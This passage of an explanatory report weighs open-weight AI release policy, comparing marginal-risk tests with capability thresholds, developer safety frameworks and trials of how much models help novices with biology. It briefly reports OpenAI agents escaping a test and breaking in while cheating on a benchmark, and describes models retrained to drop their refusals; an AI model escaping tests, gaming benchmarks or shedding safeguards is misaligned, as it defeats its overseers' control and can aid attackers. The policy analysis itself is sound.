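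These proposals were mainly about copying and competition with China and had little to do with the weapons risks that NTIA wanted the government to track. American companies that relied on the Chinese models had reason to worry. On July 22, more than 200 startups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, warning that it would weaken them and help create a monopoly among the largest AI companies, as The Indian Express reported in *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

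### The letter of July 24, 2026

Two days later a group of larger companies published the industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and many American military systems. Startups, universities and public institutions can build on a downloaded model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Competition would spread from model developers to cloud services, chips and applications. Customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier.

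The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are just as capable. Closed models can be stolen, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and if a whole economy relies on a few of them, one failure could do widespread damage. The signatories want the government to pay for shared datasets and give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They also want it to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

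This last demand goes further than NTIA's, which was for evidence of risk. A laboratory test might provide that evidence, but harm has to happen before anyone can demonstrate it. A government can reasonably wait for demonstrated harm from something like a biased hiring tool, but waiting is much harder to defend when the first harm might be an epidemic. The signatories discuss attackers only in connection with cybersecurity and never mention biological or chemical weapons.

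The letter gained signatories quickly. Nvidia's first copy listed 25, and Tom's Hardware noted that none of these companies sold access to a closed frontier model (frontier models are among the most capable available). The model developers among them already published weights. By the end of that day, 32 had signed, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google joined over the weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day, including Amazon and SpaceX.

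Anthropic and Apple did not sign, and neither did Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models had helped set off the dispute. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position. It warned of biological attacks but said it had never advocated banning open-weight models, so declining to sign did not amount to asking for a ban.

### Open models for defenders

The break-in at Hugging Face that same month illustrated the signatories' claim about defence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days,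 and it sent neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials outside the company.

Hugging Face advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers can also reduce the problem by placing fewer restrictions on trusted defenders. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already have such programmes. But vetted access would not keep sensitive data in-house, and a company under attack may not have time to apply.

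According to Axios, OpenAI's agents broke in after escaping from a test, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. This supports the signatories' point that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. But OpenAI still controlled the weights after the break-in, and it arranged for the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

The defence argument is much weaker for biology. A company can fix a software flaw within hours of finding it and send the correction to every customer, whereas a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and people may die in the meantime. Open models could help vaccine researchers, but a closed developer could identify and vet these researchers and give them access. A defender of open release would have to show that many useful biologists could not get such access, or that they need to modify the weights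 themselves.

### What open models are worth to users

A test that counts only added risk would be biased against open release, so it also needs an estimate of the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the economic benefits were largely undocumented, and the evidence has improved only somewhat since.

The best-known estimate is that customers worldwide would save about $25 billion a year if they moved to open models wherever it made sense. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue calculated this in a working paper, which Nagle (2025) introduced to general readers in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many competing models. MIT Sloan reports that open models achieved about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run, yet closed models still handled nearly 80% of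 the tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Nagle and Yue calculated that the switch would cut average spending by more than 70%.

The $25 billion is an estimate of savings that customers have not made, and they may have good reasons. In *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, closed models dominated the expensive, high-value work, and even large price differences did not fully shift demand. Some customers are probably paying for reliability that benchmarks don't measure. But the estimate also leaves out the value of open models for privacy and research, and any effect they have in keeping closed models' prices down.

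Other estimates are less specific to open weights. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates that AI chatbots benefit American consumers by $172 billion a year, based on a March 2026 survey that asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. This figure covers open and closed models together. Özcan and colleagues cite a forecast that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They infer that open-weight AI may bring similar benefits, but note that few studies have measured them.

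None of these totals measures the loss from withholding one dangerous model. If a government had blocked Kimi K3, users would still have had every earlier open model and would have lost only K3's improvement over the best of them. Anyone who discounts the danger of a new release because similar models are already available should discount its benefits for the same reason. NTIA's rule does this by comparing added risks with added benefits. Users would lose much more under a rule that blocked every future advance, because the gap between what they had and what they could have had would grow each year.

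### Who profits from openness and from restriction

Axios observed that a company's source of income helps predict its view of open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits from every new model that people want to use. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but a hospital or regional cloud company that downloads a model usually has to buy chips from another company, as Tom's Hardware points out. Cloud hosts can rent out computers for running open models without paying to train the models. Giving startups more computing power, as the letter requests, would probably also bring these companies more business.

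Open developers give away an expensive product, but they expect something in return. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to developers, and concluded that longer-term considerations are central to the decision to publish.

Closed laboratories have the opposite incentive. They sell access to models that nobody else has, and a free model of similar quality makes it harder to charge high prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the letter appeared. A rule against releasing the weights of very capable models would remove some of their competitors, whatever its effect on safety.

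Investors' reactions suggest that closed laboratories have less to gain from restrictions on open release than their critics suppose, though they still have something to gain. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices around two major Chinese open releases. In January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% after DeepSeek released R1, because investors thought that AI might need fewer chips. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while futures linked to OpenAI fell 5% and those linked to Anthropic fell 1.8%. The biggest losers were other Chinese laboratories that publish weights, including Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM-5.2, which lost 35%. Other news also moved prices on those days, so Taboga does not attribute the falls to the releases alone. He argues that open weights mostly shift profits within the industry, and that large companies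 keep an advantage through their existing customers, bundled products and reputation.

Some companies also took positions you would not expect from how they make money. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although most of what they offer is closed. Amazon, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed. However, these companies gave up little by signing, because it did not commit them to release anything.

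An argument may be correct even if the person making it has a motive. Both camps have motives, so rejecting arguments on that basis would mean rejecting both sides. Nvidia would profit from open weights and Anthropic from restrictions, regardless of whether open weights make hospitals safer or a model can help a terrorist. Motives also differ among those who favor openness. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, notes that President Xi Jinping praised openness at a conference in Shanghai a week before the letter appeared, and his reasons surely differed from Mozilla's.

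A company's self-interest matters more when outsiders cannot check its claims. Anyone can assess the reasoning in the letter or look up what a model costs to run, but few people can check a closed laboratory's private tests of dangerous biology or a chip maker's assurance that the benefits will outweigh the harm. Companies may also publish only the results that suit them. This is a good reason to have the tests repeated by independent evaluators funded by neither camp.

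### Evidence that may come too late

The marginal-risk position relies on evidence that may come too late. The most convincing evidence that a model helps people build weapons would be an attack, and by then the weights would have been widely copied.

NTIA anticipated this objection and replied that the best closed models usually gain an ability before open ones do, so testing closed models can give early warning. It called the interval between the two the "policymaking runway" and said that restrictions work best before an ability first appears in an open-weight model. Uplift experiments can also supply the evidence without an attack. NTIA also argued that an early ban would mean researchers learn less about what open models can do.

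This is a good reply, but it depends on open models lagging closed ones by long enough for governments to act. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. According to Taboga, the open model Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading index of general ability when it came out, behind two closed models. If the lag is only a few months, a government would have to run a careful experiment, agree on what the results mean and pass a rule that the courts will accept, all within that time. NTIA also recognised that the effect of restrictions depends on other countries adopting similar ones, and the strongest open models now come from China.

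Some dangerous models may appear without warning. NTIA noted that certain biological design tools, which work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary language, have only hundreds of millions of weights. A university group might train and publish one before any closed company has built something similar.

Advocates of the marginal-risk test could meet much of the objection by choosing the experiments and thresholds in advance and testing each new closed model as it appears. They would then require evidence of ability, as NTIA did, rather than demonstrated harms, as in the industry letter. But experiments on human skill are often small and their results ambiguous. If officials still had no clear answer when an equally capable open model was ready, a default of openness would allow its release, which they could not undo if the next experiment showed a serious danger.

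## The case for withholding weights above a capability threshold

Advocates of a capability threshold agree that openness is usually good but would reverse the default for the most capable models. If tests leave it unclear whether a model could give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, they would keep its weights private until the developer shows that it could not. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would open advanced models "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They accept that nobody has yet seen catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model but don't treat this as evidence of safety, because the models are improving fast. Developers of models clearly below the threshold could keep publishing as they do now.

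### Amodei's reply to the industry letter

Dario Amodei answered the industry letter on July 27, 2026, in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He also called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this, and the most dangerous model may be one a government trains in secret for its army and security services. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will not reliably do what their developers intend. He thinks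 open weights may well be riskier than closed ones in these cases, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them.

Amodei thinks that barring American companies from using Chinese models would not address the danger from either the Chinese government or terrorists. The government would still have the models, and a ban on legitimate American businesses would be unlikely to affect terrorists. He would instead stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. To prevent misuse, he wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed and from any country. He says the testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too.

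He welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. A legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June gives an idea of where the company would draw the line. It covers only developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt small companies, but also miss a small specialised biology model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

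Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it would help attackers more. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. His example of such a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

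Amodei presents this as a worry that tests should confirm or refute, so his position is closer to NTIA's than the public quarrel suggested. But NTIA would have left weights unrestricted until the government had significant evidence of risk, while Amodei wants every capable model tested first. He does not say in the post what test result should stop an open release, or whether a company could still sell access to a closed model with the same result. The companies' own safety frameworks come closer to answering these questions.

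### Where developers draw the line

These frameworks are mostly voluntary documents in which a company states what abilities would lead it to add safeguards or withhold a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) reported an emerging consensus among the Forum's member companies on a core threshold for biology. The companies' wordings overlap but are far from identical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wordings of three companies. The table adds the current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and both versions of Meta's framework.

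| Developer and level | Who receives the help | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | The model can "significantly help" them make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The model can "functionally substitute" for one of a few hundred leading specialists in developing a new weapon |
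| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta 2025, High | Attackers of low or high skill | "Significant uplift" towards a scenario that could lead to catastrophe |
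| Meta 2026, High | Attackers of low or high skill | The model could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents the danger from growing unnoticed in small steps. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, each slightly more helpful to a weapon-maker than the last. None adds much compared with the model before it, but the tenth may be far more helpful than anything that existed in 2021. A threshold with a fixed baseline would rule out releasing the tenth model, while a marginal-risk test might allow all ten. Critics can reply that withholding the tenth does little good when the ninth is already public.

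The frameworks also differ in how carefully they describe the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined the policies of twelve developers. Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", while Nvidia and Cohere do not describe an attacker at all. Without such a description, evaluators cannot tell whether to test the model with students or with virologists. Zhang found that leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no descriptions, even though open-weight developers cannot correct a mistake after release.

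### What a company does when a model crosses

Anthropic still sells closed models that reach its lower level, but it adds filters that check requests and answers, makes exceptions for trusted users, and guards the weights more closely. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to keep these protections whatever its competitors do. The level now applies to ordinary products such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model that Anthropic treats as having reached it.

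A developer who publishes weights cannot keep such filters in place. Anthropic recommends that any developer at the lower level make a strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Publishing gives everyone the weights, so an open developer could meet this standard only by showing that they are safe in anyone's hands. Anthropic does not describe its recommendation as a rule against open release, but it would usually rule out releasing the weights of a model that has crossed the threshold.

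Anterola and colleagues express the same idea in numbers. For each way of carrying out an attack, they estimate:

Expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm with and without AI, then multiply the difference by a factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, below 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can be above 1 for open weights. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model would add ten expected deaths a year as a public service. If the factor were 0.1 for vetted access and 3 for open weights, the model would add one expected death a year with vetted access and thirty with open weights. The factors they use for cyberattacks are their own assumptions, and for biology they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit.

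Meta's frameworks are especially relevant because the company publishes some of its models and keeps others closed. Its February 2025 framework (Meta, 2025) listed "Do not release" for the High level and "Stop development" for Critical, the level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed these measures to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with mitigations".

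Dropping the words "Do not release" makes the policy easier to bend, but the change is smaller than it looks. The 2025 version also told staff to reduce a High model's risk to moderate, the level at which Meta would release it. The new version requires them to have validated the mitigations before deployment. It is also stricter about which dangers count as new, the only kind either version covers. The 2025 text compared a model with all existing tools, which could include other companies' AI, while the 2026 text leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison. Meta's *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* says that the standards apply to both open and closed releases. For an open release, Meta should count only mitigations that a user cannot easily undo, which would exclude filters on its own servers.

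### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to apply a threshold to an open release. In July 2025 it delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, for more safety tests. It assumed that hostile users would retrain the model once they had the weights, so it privately trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological tasks relevant to weapons and tested that version.

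OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below its High level. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI also compared the results with those of other open and closed models, concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than what already existed, and published the weights in August. Zhang instead describes OpenAI as finding that the release could add new biological capabilities. Both descriptions can be true, because the added capabilities may be small. OpenAI therefore used both a threshold and a judgement of marginal risk, and accepted a small increase in danger.

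The assumption about hostile users was sound, since hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals soon appeared online. Testing the retrained model was therefore far more informative than testing how often the original refused. But the tests were limited to the training techniques OpenAI had in 2025, and the weights will still be available when people have better techniques.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI relied on its own framework, without outside oversight, and compared gpt-oss with a changing baseline. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Even so, a threshold need not amount to a ban, since OpenAI released gpt-oss after testing for the worst case and finding the model below the threshold.

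### Release in tiers

A threshold with only two outcomes, publishing or withholding, would deny useful models to many harmless people. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose tiers that depend on how safe a developer can show a model to be:

- Most models would stay open to everyone, and developers need not withdraw those already published.
- A model that exceeds a safety threshold but offers clear scientific benefits could go to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked.
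- Other researchers could work with a model in a closed test environment, without receiving the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

The idea of checked access comes from medical research. Scientists already have to apply to use the genetic and health records in dbGaP, an American database, and UK Biobank, and must protect the data they receive. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because leaks of model weights are harder to contain. A leak of medical records harms the people in them, but the database's managers can still refuse the next applicant. If one laboratory leaks a model's weights, the effect is much the same as if the developer had published them. The test environment avoids this problem, but it is less useful to a scientist who needs to retrain the model or run it on confidential data.

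The tiers would also have to be the same for every developer. Özcan and colleagues note that in May 2025 Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of the weapons risk, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. This shows how little one company's caution achieves if another simply publishes its model, although it doesn't prove that R1 was the more dangerous model, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with experts in biology and chemistry, since a developer judging its own release has reasons to be lenient.

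A developer's decision to publish is only one of several that could lead to an attack. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that such an attack has happened and ask which choices made it possible. They consider mistakes by developers, distributors and governments at every stage of a model's life, and finish with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack. Distributors matter more for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model usually controls access to it, while a site that hosts downloads decides for itself whether to carry a model or a copy with the refusals removed.

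### Weights as weapons technology

Some people go further and would treat weights above the threshold as weapons technology, which governments license, guard and keep off the open market. Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues made an early version of the argument in 2023, in the study that Kapoor and colleagues later found incomplete. Gopal's team had volunteers ask two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain a pandemic virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but one retrained to drop its refusals gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. The team concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire such weapons, however good the safeguards. Anyone who accepts that conclusion has a reason to consider arms control, though the study did not propose it.

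Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. Özcan and colleagues suggest more cautiously that keeping some models from most of the world may prove safest, especially if governments and technical experts agree on it. Anthropic's upper level already implies something similar for the company's own weights, which it would want to protect from well-resourced thieves.

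The United States has also used export controls on AI models. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models in June 2026 after a government export-control directive. Both measures applied to closed models, so neither covered the releases that most worry Gopal and Hinton.

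Model weights resemble weapon designs in that they spread easily and are hard to recall, but the comparison is weaker in other ways. A weapon design has few peaceful uses, while a general-purpose model may help millions of people with their work for every person who wants to misuse it. Inspectors also cannot watch for scarce materials, as they do with nuclear weapons, because copying weights requires none. The comparison is most convincing for a specialised model trained on hazardous biological data, because the public would lose little if it were withheld.

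### Wordings that models outgrow

The main practical objection to thresholds is that their wording is vague. In early 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's April report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic admitted that "many models already" give significant help of this kind if the wording is taken literally. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and held that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. It added that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed even the lower threshold.

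On May 26, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the upper level so that a model meets it only if it can stand in for a scarce specialist. Anthropic (2026) explained that it wanted the threshold to match the danger it had in mind more closely. Claude Opus 4.8 came out two days later, and the report on it called the change a clarification. Two commentaries rejected that description. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* calls the new wording "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and doubts that a shortage of leading specialists is the only obstacle that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* agrees that the revision made the threshold harder to pass, and questions Anthropic's decision not to run new evaluations.

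The critics are right that a model must now give more help to cross the threshold, but Anthropic's policy has also lowered the amount of harm required. The earlier version required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the current one includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that fully replaced a specialist on a weapon of that scale would cross the new threshold and might not have crossed the old one. The new wording is also more precise and easier to test, and a company that never revised its first definition would have to keep using it even if it was bad.

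The release of Claude Mythos 5 makes the revision harder to defend. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the upper level but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which is very close to the wording it had just replaced. Safeguards may be enough for a closed model. But if a company published the weights of a similarly capable model, people would have it without safeguards, and it would still count as below the upper level under the new wording.

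Under the threshold position, developers must show that a model cannot give serious help with weapons, which may be impossible to establish by testing. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but not to be safe. A model may give no dangerous help in a test because the evaluators prompted it poorly, and someone else may later prompt it more effectively. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it warned that such assurances might soon become impossible.

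If developers had to prove with certainty that a model was harmless, no capable model could qualify for release and the threshold would become a permanent ban. Advocates can ask for less, as OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss shows. OpenAI did not prove the model harmless, but it made a serious attempt to elicit the model's most dangerous capabilities and reported the results. Regulators could require the same of every developer whose model is near the threshold and have outsiders repeat the test. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, asks the company to work with third parties on new tests for the upper level, use more human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

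### The interests of those who propose thresholds

A strict threshold would help closed laboratories against their competitors, and it would also burden open-weight developers more than closed ones. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it was, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. Both companies could still sell their models. For an open-weight developer, the same precaution could mean not releasing the model at all. If Sonnet 5.5 is over the lower line, many of the best open models might be too, and a strict rule could end open release near the frontier.

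Self-interest does not explain everything the advocates have proposed. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models that would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and he wants the testing requirement to cover closed models. OpenAI and Meta apply thresholds even though both publish weights, and Özcan and colleagues have no model to sell.

Anthropic states in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether those arguments are good enough. It adds that it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not, because the developers with the weakest protections would then determine how fast the field moves. A company that voluntarily withholds weights faces the same problem. It gives up users and revenue, and the public gains little safety if a competitor publishes an equally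 capable model a few months later.

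## How much AI models help people build weapons

A marginal-risk test and a capability threshold both require measuring how much a model helps someone trying to build a weapon. Early studies mostly scored written answers and plans. Since 2025, researchers have run larger trials, including one in a working biology laboratory, and Anthropic has published cases of scientists using its models for research that might have served a weapons programme. Most of the evidence concerns biology, and it is mixed. Models help beginners a great deal with tasks on a computer, but the one large laboratory trial found no clear effect on whether beginners completed the laboratory tasks.

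### Beginners at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and were given eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the usual safety filters, which a downloaded model would also lack.

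The participants attempted five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to find out how to do each task, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five without (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture (keeping living cells growing in dishes) came closest to significance, with success rates of 69% with models and 55% without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, this gap was slightly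 wider and was statistically significant. The group with models also mastered cell culture about six days sooner.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger effect. In a survey, they predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without them. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, says that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat because of the result.

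### What nine successes can show

Only nine people finished, so chance could easily have changed the result. If six more people in the group with models had succeeded, AI could have appeared to double a beginner's chances. Hong and colleagues calculate that the ratio between the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24, which would mean models cut a beginner's chances by about three quarters, to 2.62, which would mean they more than doubled them. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

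Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to an LLM multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that models help at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison. Based on this analysis, the best guess is that mid-2025 models give beginners a modest benefit. No effect or a doubling is also plausible, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

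The records of partial progress support the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each step. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22. Models helped people start sooner and get further, and a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. The exception was the final step of a difficult task, so beginners may still get stuck near the end, where a vague or wrong answer can ruin their earlier work.

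The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and many used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined images of their cells or equipment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

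In November 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concludes that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which held the participants back along with their own clumsiness. In one of its examples, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model gets both right. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones.

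Trials like this are slow. Four people worked on this one for more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The cost, which METR puts at $1.9 million, was still comparable to that of a leading set of biology test questions. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between, but acknowledges that this plan does not work for irreversible releases.

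### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when beginners did all their work on a computer ("in silico"). The researchers gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems from eight sets of questions relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Participants with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and beginners with models beat the experts on three of them.

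The comparison with experts was not quite fair, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners could have gotten more out of them. About 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so in mid-2025, at least, closed models' refusals were not much of an obstacle to this kind of question.

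On other tests, models score far higher than specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge of how to solve practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. On a version with images, experts averaged 22%, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

One trial of beginners found a fourfold improvement and the other found hardly any. The trials used models from about the same time, so newer AI cannot account for the difference. But they set different tasks. Beginners answering a written question are given the problem and usually the right technical terms. At the bench, they must notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, judge whether the answer makes sense, and then carry it out by hand.

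Small chances of failure also compound over a long procedure. Suppose a project has ten steps and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is about 11%. If a model's advice raised the chance at each step to 85%, the chance of finishing would rise to about 20%. Most attempts would still fail, but nearly twice as many would succeed.

High test scores can also mislead because a grader may accept an answer that would not work in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to drop one of its automated DNA-design tests for this reason. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that performance on such tests does not show that a model can carry out an entire experiment.

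Before Active Site's trial, hands-on studies had at most about ten participants or were brief. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten beginners attempted a routine procedure with bacteria. Those with access to an AI model seemed to do somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### How much protection inexperience gives

Many people who doubt the danger point to tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that no text can convey. If building a weapon requires it, better answers from a chatbot will not help much.

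In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that words can convey much more of the skill needed to build a weapon than safety assessments assume. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and to earlier efforts to write down every step of making a contagious virus. They also questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

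Brent and McKelvey's evidence consists of conversations with models. Experts can check whether a model's instructions look correct, but Active Site's participants had newer models that could also produce step-by-step instructions, and very few completed the core tasks. The bomb-maker's case shows how much a patient and determined person can learn alone, and that the barrier was already weaker than people thought. But he worked without AI, so his case doesn't show how much a model would lower that barrier.

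Jia, Bostock and Mak (October 2026), SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. They warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience for security.

Active Site's results give this view some support. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without a model managed it. If beginners can learn such a skill from videos, their inexperience protects the public less than many people hoped, but the model also made less difference. Few participants in either group completed the harder tasks, so inexperience may still give some protection.

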